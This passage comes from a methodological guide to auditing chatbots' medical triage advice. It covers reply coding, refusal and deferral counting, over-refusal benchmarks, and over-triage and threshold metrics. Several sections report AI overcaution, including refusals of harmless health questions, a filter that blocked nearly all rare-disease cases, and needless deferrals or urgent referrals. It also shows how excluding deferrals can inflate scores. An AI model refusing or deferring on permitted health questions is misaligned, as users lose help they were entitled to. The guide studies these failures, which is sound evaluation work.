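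A practical compromise is to run the full set through the API and then repeat a sample in the app, including as many self-care cases as possible. The team should use a new conversation each time, turn memory off, and record the date, the model name and any instructions. Instructions matter even when the case stays the same. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%. With only a request for a letter, they had scored 86.7% and 81.7%. (The clinician instruction had just one run per case.)

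### Checking the coders

Hundreds of replies are a lot for clinicians to read, so most recent audits use a language model to classify them. Three of these audits compared the model's classifications with people's.

| Audit | Replies checked | Automated coder and human agreed | Two humans agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcuityBench | 132 | 74.8% and 83.8% | 73.3% |
| CARE-Bench | 120 | 95.0% and 85.0% | 90.0% |
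| Format replication | 24, mostly difficult | at least one of two coders matched the physician in 14 of 23 | only one human |

In AcuityBench and CARE-Bench, the automated coder agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human coder, though its codes could still be wrong. Agreement may have been lower in AcuityBench because its scale is finer, separating an appointment within weeks from one within 48 hours. CARE-Bench puts most such visits in one category. It also limited the length of replies, which may have contributed to the difference.

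Coders also differ in how readily they judge a reply to have no clear level. Of the 132 replies in AcuityBench, one coder marked one as unclear and the other marked 15. The 73.3% figure excludes those replies. An audit that requires coders to assign a level to every reply would not show this difference.

The ketoacidosis table shows how much the results can depend on which judge classifies the replies. For the original wording in free text, the first judge found five misses in six replies and the second found one in the same six. The two judges disagreed on only 11.5% of all free-text replies to patient-style messages, so a low overall rate of disagreement can hide serious disagreement about particular cases.

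The physician's check in the replication also revealed a problem with the question coders were asked. In the first round, the physician's labels often differed from the judges'. For 15 disputed replies, the team then asked separately what the reply recommended and what the physician would have advised. The physician agreed with at least one judge about what the reply recommended in all 15 cases, and with both in ten. The physician's own advice fell within the accepted range in only six. Most of the remaining disagreement was therefore about the reference labels. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but the sample was small and deliberately difficult, so this is weak evidence about the models' safety in general.

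### A procedure for coding replies

Coders should record the reply's advice to the user, even if they disagree with it. They should not know the reference label or which chatbot wrote the reply. They need to fill in several fields because a single urgency code is not enough. The table shows the ketoacidosis and sore throat replies described above.

| Field | Ketoacidosis reply | Sore throat reply |
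|---|---|---|
| Main action now | see a clinician | rest at home |
| Timing | today | no visit needed |
| Check that could change the advice now | ketones and glucose: emergency department if high or unavailable | none |
| Sign to watch for later | none | fever for more than three days: see a doctor |
| Question to the user | none | none |

The coders first compare the main action the chatbot recommends, and its timing, with the reference label. If the scale has no same-day level, they should record "today" instead of converting it to "24–48 hours". A warning about later symptoms counts as a referral only if the patient already has those symptoms.

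When a reply's advice depends on something the user can check now, the coders look for the answer in the case or its script and score the advice that applies. For example, if a reply says to see a doctor today only if the temperature is above 39°C, and the patient's temperature is 38°C, the coders score the reply as not recommending a doctor. If the answer is missing, the audit should report two over-triage rates, one assuming the mildest advice applies and one assuming the most urgent does.

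If the chatbot asks a question before giving any advice, the tester supplies the scripted answer and the coders score the next reply. The coders should also record whether the question could have changed the triage level, so a chatbot doesn't get credit for asking about irrelevant details. If a reply contains both a question and advice, they code both. Coders also need an "unclear" option for replies that still don't fit. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) gave its automated coder one when it sorted clinicians' replies into six levels of urgency, because the coder might otherwise have treated a visit to a family doctor and one to a physiotherapist as equally urgent.

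Two coders should work independently on every reply. If both are language models, people should also code a random sample of at least 100 replies, with extra self-care cases because over-triage is most common there. An automated coder is a safer choice if it comes from a company whose chatbots are not in the audit. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both as a coder and as one of the tested models, though they checked and found no sign that it agreed with people more often on OpenAI's replies.

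The team should calculate agreement between the coders before they discuss their differences, and publish it for each triage level along with each coder's over-triage rate. If one coder finds 30% over-triage in the self-care cases and the other finds 45%, readers need to see both figures and the replies the coders classified differently.

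## Counting refusals and referrals that name no urgency

Even two careful coders cannot assign a triage level to some replies. These replies belong in the last column of the grid of labels and advice, with the refusals and deferrals. Leaving that column out of the error rates made little difference in the OpenEvidence audit, but it could hide most of the excessive caution in a chatbot that often avoids naming a level.

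### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user writes, "I've had a sore throat and a mild fever since yesterday. Do I need to see a doctor?" The table gives four invented replies.

| Type of reply | Example | Triage level |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with medical questions." | none |
| Partial answer | "Most sore throats come from a virus, though some are bacterial. Warm drinks can ease the pain." | none |
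| Deferral | "Please talk to a healthcare professional about your symptoms." | none |
| Full answer with a disclaimer | "You can look after this at home with rest and fluids. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. I'm an AI, not a doctor." | A, home |

A triage score treats the refusal, the partial answer and the deferral alike, but they affect the user differently. The refusal gives no help. The partial answer gives useful information but leaves open whether the user should see a doctor. The deferral probably leads to an appointment the user doesn't need.

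Disclaimers often include a line such as "always consult a doctor", which makes them easy to confuse with deferrals. A coder can tell them apart by ignoring that line. If the reply still tells the user to stay at home, the line was a disclaimer. If no advice about where to seek care remains, the reply was a deferral.

Published tests define refusal differently. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counts a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and offers nothing of substance, so the deferral in the table would not count. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) treats general safety advice without a direct answer as a sign of refusal, so the deferral would probably count there. *CARES* (2025) sorts replies into refuse, caution and accept, with no separate category for a partial answer.

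The oddest definition is in *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which asks models to check cancer treatment recommendations. It uses "clinical over-refusal" for any case where a model fails to label a partially supported recommendation correctly, even if the model calls it fully supported, which is an error of too little caution. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the audit also publishes its definition, preferably with examples.

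### How over-refusal tests work

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it contains alarming words. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "kill cancer cells", a phrase a patient might well use when asking about chemotherapy.

To measure excessive refusal, researchers collect harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and count how many the model refuses. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs harmful requests that the model should refuse. For example, the test might include a parent asking how much ibuprofen a six-year-old can safely take, and someone else asking how to make the child ill without a doctor noticing.

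*OR-Bench* (2024) was the first large test of this kind, with 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. Of the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.878. If this link were unavoidable, developers could reduce over-refusal only by making models less safe.

A newer test suggests that a model can be safe without refusing everything that sounds risky, although the test did not use health questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and this rate had almost no correlation (−0.099) with how often they complied with harmful ones.

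### Health-ORSC-Bench

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the largest over-refusal test for health, *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They collected 2,306 harmful health requests and had a language model, Kimi-K2, rewrite them as harmless ones. They then screened the rewrites with seven moderation models and kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four classified as harmless. They tested 30 models on these prompts and published detailed results for a "hard" set of 1,000. The table shows five of the models, with a separate column for the category closest to triage.

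| Model | Refused, all hard prompts | Refused, unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 60.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.7% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The hard set contains only prompts that at least ten of the same 30 models had refused, so its average refusal rate, which was 42%, could not have been lower than 33%. At most three models had refused each prompt in the "easy" set, so the average there could not exceed 10%. These figures therefore do not mean that GPT-5 refuses two-thirds of harmless health questions. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model refuses such questions.

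Some of the prompts may not be harmless either. Kimi-K2 was instructed to avoid language that might trigger moderation but keep the original intention, and to use metaphor if the request was too sensitive. One of the resulting prompts asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". This appears to be a request to make skin images support a false diagnosis, and the 15 models that refused it were arguably right. Human annotators sorted a sample of the harmful originals into categories, but Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether the rewritten versions were harmless. Prompts worded like this one are also unlike what most patients would write.

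A low refusal rate does not prove that users get an answer. The team identified refusals by searching for keywords, which can miss an unhelpful reply that contains no stock phrase. Qwen-Max almost never refused by this measure, but another model, Grok-4, rated only about 70% of its replies as safe and at least partly useful. The other 30% could be unsafe, unhelpful or both.

### Refusals of ordinary health questions

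Models refuse far less often when the questions are plainly worded. CLINIC put harmless questions containing alarming terms to 13 models in 15 languages. Ten refused fewer than 5% of the questions in every group of languages. The highest rates were 11.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 9.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in the group of Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. In the group that included English, neither refused more than 0.5%.

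GPT-4o-mini refused at most 0.2% in any group. It also resisted between 53% and 68% of attempts to trick it into unsafe medical advice, so it was not simply answering everything. (These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are now well behind the best ones.)

HealMed found even fewer refusals. Its researchers checked 3,600 answers to open-ended medical questions from each of four models.

| Model | Explicit refusals | Rate |
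|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 1 | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0.00% |

Fourteen of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu and none were in English, so an English-only audit would have missed them all. The strict definition also keeps these rates low, but *Faithfulness vs. Safety* used a broader definition and still found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers. Many of its prompts supplied medical evidence and required a particular answer format, which may have made the models less likely to defer.

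Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a major exception. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 17.4% of the medical exam questions in MedQA. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and signs and asks for likely rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text test.

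Most of the MedQA refusals were on basic-science questions. Calculated from the published shares, Fable 5's refusal rate was about 30% on those questions and 3% on the clinical ones. The RareBench result is more worrying for triage, because patients would also enter a list of symptoms.

The likely cause was a separate program that screened messages for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad filter so that it could release the model sooner, then rewrote the rules to allow harmless uses. The change cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

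Many app users may never have seen these refusals because, according to Anthropic, the app switches to another model by default when the filter flags a message. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and found no sign of such a switch. Refusals found through an API are therefore worth checking in the app.

### Advice to see a professional, and disclaimers

Advice to see a professional is much more common than refusal. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. Each case was written from the points of view of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. A language model recorded whether each reply recommended seeing a professional and whether it included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the chatbot was not a doctor.

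Overall, 85% of replies recommended consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The recommendation appeared in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, compared with 66% of replies to clinicians. The table shows some results for cases described in the patient's own words.

| Model | Recommended a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
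| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Most of these recommendations were probably not deferrals. The replies named an average of 14 treatments or other resources each, so users usually got a good deal of information besides the recommendation. Most of the cases also involved conditions for which professional help is reasonable, such as major depression or anorexia. The researchers did not record how soon the replies told people to seek help, so we cannot tell from their figures how many replies were too cautious or too vague.

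Advice to consult a professional is also hard to code consistently. Two human coders agreed 77% of the time on whether a reply contained it, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.39. For disclaimers, agreement was 93% and alpha was 0.79. The human coders found advice to consult a professional in 74% of replies, and the language model labelled 85% as containing it. Coders would probably agree more often if asked two narrower questions: whether seeing a clinician is the main advice, and whether the reply gives a time for doing so.

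Disclaimers, by contrast, have become rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, running the tests from February to April 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the rates for 2023 (12.4%) and 2024 (7.5%) fit the same trend.

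This decline does not show that chatbots have become less cautious about where to send people. Sharma and colleagues did not count "consult your physician" as a disclaimer, because it doesn't mention the model's limits. A chatbot could drop every disclaimer and still tell everyone with a sore throat to see a doctor. The decline is also not universal. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in their test, but Grok 4.3 gave one in more than half of its replies to patients and caregivers in the later mental health audit. The two tests used different questions, though, and mental health questions have tended to get more disclaimers.

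Some safety tests reward the wording that an audit of caution should examine. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), each additional hedging phrase was associated with a safety score 2.4 points higher on a 15-point scale. The researchers regard hedging as a sign of safety and treat referral to a professional as compliance. This may suit the difficult questions they asked, but a chatbot that told every parent to call the paediatrician about a grazed knee could score very well on such a scale.

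Outright refusal of ordinary health questions is now rare unless a separate filter blocks the reply. Deferral is probably more common, but the evidence is limited because none of these studies counted deferrals in self-care cases. The judges in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' companion study classed only about 7% of one small model's replies as deferred, whereas 95% of replies to patients and caregivers in the mental health audit recommended a professional. An auditor who counted every mention of a doctor as a deferral would therefore greatly overstate how often chatbots defer.

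### A hundred self-care cases

Even a modest number of deferrals can change an audit's main result. Suppose a chatbot is given 100 self-care cases. It correctly tells 50 patients to stay at home, sends 20 to urgent care, defers on 25 and refuses to answer five. The over-triage rate depends on how the auditor counts the last 30.

| Treatment of deferrals and refusals | Calculation | Over-triage rate |
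|---|---|---|
| Keep both in the total, count neither as over-triage | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Drop both | 20 of 70 | 29% |
| Count deferrals as over-triage, drop refusals | 45 of 95 | 47% |
| Count both as over-triage | 50 of 100 | 50% |

Counting refusals as errors can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. Fable 5's accuracy on MedQA was 79.7% when refusals counted as errors and 96.6% when they were excluded.

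Dropping both groups also lets a developer improve the score without improving the advice. If 15 of the 20 urgent referrals became deferrals, the over-triage rate would fall from 29% to 9% (5 of 55), although the chatbot would still give the right advice to only 50 patients.

The 50% figure is harder to manipulate, but it is not quite an over-triage rate, because it includes refusals, which don't send the user anywhere. It is clearer to report that 20% of patients were sent to urgent care, 25% got a deferral and 5% got a refusal, so half did not get the right advice.

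### The same deferral in an emergency

In an emergency, the same deferral is a miss, because the patient may wait for an appointment instead of calling an ambulance. Suppose the chatbot also answers 100 emergencies and gives the same number of deferrals and refusals.

| Cases | Correct level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Deferral | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 self-care | 50 | 20 | impossible | 25 | 5 |
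| 100 emergencies | 65 | impossible | 5 | 25 | 5 |

If the auditor drops the deferrals and refusals in the last two columns, emergency sensitivity is 93% (65 of 70), although the chatbot sent only 65% of all emergency patients to emergency care. The chatbot therefore looks both less overcautious and safer than it is. A single deferral rate of 25% for all 200 cases would not correct this, because it would combine unnecessary appointments with missed emergencies.

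At the levels in between, a chatbot that defers tells the patient roughly where to go but not when. The omission matters little if the patient needs an appointment in the coming weeks, but it matters more if they should see a doctor within 48 hours, because they might wait much longer.

An audit should therefore publish a row like these for every triage level, with deferrals and refusals in separate columns. Partial answers that give no advice about care need their own column if there are more than a few. The audit can count disclaimers separately, because they don't change the triage level. Coders should record a refusal as emergency advice if it includes an instruction to call an ambulance now.

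Auditors with small samples should be careful about claiming that a chatbot never refuses. Even with no refusals in 50 self-care cases, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 6%.

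## Scoring caution separately from skill

A chatbot may send too many people to hospital because it is poor at telling serious illness from mild, or because it recommends emergency care at the slightest risk even though it can tell them apart well. The first problem calls for a better model, but the second may only need a different cut-off for recommending emergency care. Overall accuracy, the score audits usually report first, doesn't distinguish between these problems or show whether the wrong advice was too urgent or not urgent enough.

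### Two chatbots with the same accuracy

Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, each answer 40 cases, ten at each of the four triage levels from A (home) to D (emergency). Every reply names a level, so there are no refusals or deferrals to count.

| Reference label | X: A | X: B | X: C | X: D | Y: A | Y: B | Y: C | Y: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, weeks | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
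| C, 24–48 hours | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| D, emergency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Chatbots X and Y each triage 24 of 40 cases correctly. Of the remaining 16, X over-triages 15 and under-triages one, while Y under-triages 15 and over-triages one. The scores below show this difference.

| Score | How to calculate it | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct replies ÷ all cases | 60% | 60% |
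| Over-triage at A, B, C | replies too urgent ÷ cases at that level | 60%, 50%, 40% | 10%, 0%, 0% |
| Under-triage at B, C, D | replies not urgent enough ÷ cases at that level | 0%, 0%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| Mean signed error | sum of (advice − label) ÷ all cases | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Emergency sensitivity | emergencies sent to emergency care ÷ all emergencies | 90% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | non-emergencies sent to emergency care ÷ all non-emergencies | 17% | 0% |

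To calculate the mean signed error, the auditor numbers the urgency levels from 1 to 4, subtracts the label from the advice in each case, and averages the differences. Telling a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor within 48 hours counts as +2, and telling a stroke patient the same counts as −1. X's advice is on average 0.4 levels too urgent.

The mean signed error is a useful summary, but opposite errors cancel out. A chatbot that moved every home-care patient up one level and every emergency down one would get half of these 40 cases wrong and still score zero. The score would make a system like ChatGPT Health, whose advice tended towards the middle of the scale, look better than it is. An audit should also give the error rates for each level.

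The false-alarm rate is also incomplete because it counts only referrals to emergency care. It misses ten of X's 15 over-triage errors, which sent someone to an ordinary appointment too soon or without need. The same problem occurs with real data. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health over-triaged most home-care cases but sent none of those patients to an emergency department. An auditor counting only false alarms would have found nothing wrong with its advice on these cases.

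### Scores that hide over-triage

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that, like Ceney and colleagues' scoring, counts over-triage as a success. The study tested two AI triage tools on 10,030 records of emergency patients, using a five-level scale common in American hospitals. The better tool chose the exact level for 57.5% of patients and over-triaged 29.5%. Its "acceptable accuracy", which also credits advice one level too urgent, was 86.1%, so this measure counted about 97% of the over-triage errors as correct.

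Heerschap and colleagues also publish the over-triage rate, so readers can correct for the effect. Their results by level are more alarming than the totals, because the tool under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those in the most urgent category, nearly always by one level.

Kopka and Feufel's *symptomcheckR*, a software package for scoring symptom checkers, calculates the same kind of safety score, which would be 97.5% for chatbot X and 62.5% for Y. To balance this, it also calculates the share of errors in which the advice was too urgent, which is 94% for X and 6% for Y. A chatbot whose only error in a hundred cases was recommending a needless appointment would score 100% on this second measure.

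*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* recommends that audits report several scores, including these two and accuracy at each level. It omits the false-alarm rate, which readers cannot calculate from the other scores because those do not show where the misjudged patients were sent. The simplest remedy is to publish the whole grid of labels and advice, so that anyone can calculate any of these scores.

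The direction of errors matters because less accurate chatbots are not always more cautious. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 150 replies from each.

| Model | Exact match | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
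| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% |

(About 11% to 12% of each chatbot's replies missed the exact level but fell within a range the study accepted, and neither error rate includes them.)

Grok 4.1 was 14 percentage points less accurate than ChatGPT-5.5, but its over-triage rate was only two points higher, while its under-triage rate was almost three times as high. Making Grok less cautious would probably have made its advice worse.

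### Discrimination and threshold

A system decides whether to send someone to hospital in two steps. It first estimates, explicitly or not, how likely an emergency is, then recommends emergency care if the estimate is above a threshold. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank more urgent cases above less urgent ones, and it does not depend on the threshold.

The next table shows invented estimates for seven patients, two of whom have an emergency, and what the same system would do at three thresholds.

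| Patient | Estimated probability of an emergency | Threshold 60% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke (emergency) | 90% | hospital | hospital | hospital |
| Bell's palsy | 50% | no | hospital | hospital |
| Severe asthma (emergency) | 40% | no | hospital | hospital |
| New daily headache | 15% | no | no | hospital |
| Sprained ankle | 5% | no | no | no |
| Itchy rash | 3% | no | no | no |
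| Sore throat | 1% | no | no | no |
| **Emergency sensitivity** | | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The medical judgement is the same in all three columns. At a threshold of 60%, the system misses the asthma patient. At 10%, it sends two people to hospital unnecessarily. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% adds a false alarm without catching anyone new.

No threshold can correct a mistake in the ranking. The system assigns Bell's palsy a higher probability of being an emergency than the asthma attack, so any threshold that sends the asthma patient to hospital also sends the patient with Bell's palsy. Better discrimination between emergencies and non-emergencies would remove that false alarm.

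The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots emergency sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. The table has two emergencies and five other patients, which makes ten pairs. The system ranks nine of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.9. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

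Real models can differ far more in their thresholds than in their discrimination. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, published in July 2026, asked models including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 to estimate the probability of an emergency in the ChatGPT Health cases and, separately, to give advice. The AUROCs were all between 0.95 and 0.99, but without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the models' false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 28%.

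Most audits record only a triage level, without any probability. Auditors can still measure discrimination by comparing pairs of cases with different labels and checking whether the chatbot gave the more urgent case more urgent advice. Chatbots X and Y each have 600 such pairs. Each put 465 in the right order and 16 in the wrong order, and gave both cases the same advice in the other 119. Kendall's tau-b turns these counts into a score between −1 and 1:

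tau-b = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / √(pairs with different labels × pairs with different advice)

For both chatbots this is (465 − 16) / √(600 × 572), or 0.77. X and Y are equally good at ranking patients and differ only in where they set the thresholds between levels. Four levels have three thresholds, so a chatbot can be too quick to recommend an appointment without being too quick to recommend an ambulance.

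### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

The most thorough attempt to separate discrimination from threshold in chatbot triage is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues. The chatbots came from eight companies, and the main runs took place between 25 and 29 March 2026. (Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, one of them as a contractor. Microsoft's own chatbot was not in the test.)

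Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. GPT-5.4 wrote a vignette for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, 112 in total, and one of the psychiatrists checked them all. The levels were self-care or an appointment already booked (A), assessment within a week (B), assessment within 24 to 48 hours (C) and immediate assessment (D). Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the vignettes into messages from a patient or a relative, typically more than 500 words long. Each chatbot had to choose a level based on a single message.

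The chatbots gave 786 wrong answers, and 763 of them (97.1%) were too urgent. The other 23 (5.5% of the 415 emergency trials) were emergencies that a chatbot put at level C.

| Reference label | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine | 46.2% | 53.8% | impossible |
| B, within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| D, immediate | 94.4% | impossible | 5.5% |

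(The 94.4% is the average of the chatbots' individual rates, and the 5.5% is for all emergency trials together.)

The mean signed error was +0.47 levels, and about 95% of the errors were by a single level. Four chatbots got none of the 28 level B cases right. The next table shows six of the fifteen chatbots.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Correct at level A | Emergencies missed | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
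| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 67.9% | 1 of 26 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 92.9% | 1 of 28 | +0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 60.7% | 1 of 28 | +0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 32.1% | 0 of 28 | +0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 28.6% | 8 of 28 | +0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 39.3% | 0 of 28 | +0.65 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 have the same accuracy, but DeepSeek missed no emergencies and Qwen3 missed eight. Qwen3's mean signed error looks better than DeepSeek's, partly because those eight misses cancel out some of its over-triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised nearly all the routine cases and missed only one emergency, so a chatbot can catch emergencies without over-triaging routine patients as often as GPT-5.4 did.

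Some of the over-triage came from the labels. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed on the level only 63.1% of the time. On 62 vignettes, at least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level, which was sometimes more urgent than the original label. The chatbots over-triaged 36.1% of trials on these vignettes by the original labels, but 23.1% by the clinicians' level. Even by the clinicians' level, errors that were too urgent outnumbered other errors by 214 to 37. The clinicians' ratings are also open to dispute, because they spent under two minutes on each vignette on average and only one was recorded as a psychiatrist.

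The over-triage also persisted when the prompt didn't ask for a letter. On 9 April 2026 the team reran the vignettes, asking for one sentence of advice in ordinary words. About 40% of the replies were too urgent, compared with 46% in the main test, and emergency sensitivity was slightly higher, at 96.2%. AcuityBench, by contrast, found many more missed emergencies in free text. The coding may explain part of the difference, because here the coder recorded the most urgent action in each reply, while AcuityBench required a clear referral to emergency care. A single sentence also leaves less room for other text to obscure the important advice.

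### Relabelling the psychiatric advice

The fifteen chatbots ranked the cases about equally well, with tau-b scores from 0.79 to 0.87. Their accuracy varied more, from 42% to 72%, and chatbots that ranked the cases better were not reliably more accurate. Weilnhammer and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each chatbot judges urgency on a continuous scale and cuts that scale into four levels. The model fitted the data much better when each chatbot had its own cut-offs. Letting the chatbots also differ in how closely their judgements followed the labels hardly improved the fit.

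If a chatbot ranks patients well and only its cut-offs are wrong, relabelling its advice should help. For example, it might say B for most patients who could stay at home and C for most who need an appointment within a week. Reading every B as A and every C as B would correct those answers without changing the order of any two patients.

For each chatbot, the researchers found the translation of this kind that gave the highest accuracy. They then had GPT-5.4 write new messages from the same vignettes, sent these to the 13 chatbots still available, and applied the same translations to the answers. Accuracy improved for all 13 chatbots, rising from 51.4% to 68.2% on average, and none lost emergency sensitivity. This is good evidence that much of the over-triage in this test came from the cut-offs.

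It does not prove that the translations would work for new patients. The new messages described the same 112 people with the same facts and labels, so a translation could succeed by fitting peculiarities of these cases. Working out the translations on some of the 28 combinations of condition and risk, then applying them to the others, would be a stronger test. Each level also made up a quarter of the test, and a different translation might be best for users who mostly need no urgent care. GPT-5.4 was also prompted to make the facts clearly justify each level, which probably made the vignettes easier to rank than real messages.

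This method can also create a danger that emergency sensitivity does not measure. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with an emergency to seek care within 24 to 48 hours (level C). If the translation changes C to B, the advice becomes "within a week". Emergency sensitivity stays the same because the chatbot had already missed the emergency, but the patient may wait several days longer. Anyone testing a new set of cut-offs should therefore check how far below the correct level the remaining misses fall.

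Care is also needed because the translations were meant to match the original labels, some of which the clinicians considered too low. A translation that matched those labels perfectly would make the chatbot less cautious than the clinicians were.

### From rates to people

Percentages can make it hard to see how a threshold affects a large group of users, most of whom do not have an emergency. If 200 of 10,000 users have an emergency, the base rate, meaning the share of actual users whose condition is an emergency, is 2%. Suppose two hypothetical systems advise these 10,000 users.

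| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 10% |
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 190 | 160 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 40 |
| Other users sent to emergency care | 2,744 | 980 |
| Everyone sent to emergency care | 2,934 | 1,140 |
| Share of these who have an emergency | 6.5% | 14% |

System A catches 30 more emergencies and sends 1,764 more people to hospital unnecessarily. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless trip.

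The two systems may well be equally skilled. Under the common simplification that the estimates for users with emergencies and for other users follow bell curves of the same width, System A's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.94 and System B's about 0.93. System A could be almost the same program as System B with a lower threshold.

Even System B's referrals are mostly false alarms, because 10% of 9,800 people is far more than 80% of 200. The share of referrals that are true emergencies depends on the base rate:

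share = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

| Base rate | System A: true emergencies among referrals | System B: true emergencies among referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 50% | 77% | 89% |

Audits often use a much higher proportion of emergencies than a real service would see. In a test set where half the cases are emergencies, three-quarters of System A's referrals would be justified, and the system would seem only slightly overcautious. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* warns that vignettes do not reflect the natural mix of cases, so an auditor should calculate the share of justified referrals using an estimate of the real base rate of emergencies.

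Good estimates of the base rate are hard to find, because most services know only what advice they gave. *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker* reports that the tool in an American health system told 20.6% of users to seek emergency care, including 6.7% who were told to call an ambulance. The share of users who had an emergency would be about 15% if the tool had System B's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but only 2% if its sensitivity were 95% and its false-alarm rate 19%. An auditor who took 20.6% as the base rate could greatly underestimate the share of alarms that were false.

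A tool's false-alarm rate can change when it moves from a test to real users, because the mix of patients can change. Chatbot X sent 40% of patients at level C to emergency care, 10% of those at level B and none at level A. With equal numbers at each level, its false-alarm rate is 17%. If 80% of the real users without an emergency could stay at home (level A), 15% needed an appointment within weeks (level B) and 5% needed one within 48 hours (level C), the rate would be 3.5%. Auditors should therefore report the share sent to emergency care at each level, so that a health service can calculate the rate for its own patients.

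### How many independent cases are there?

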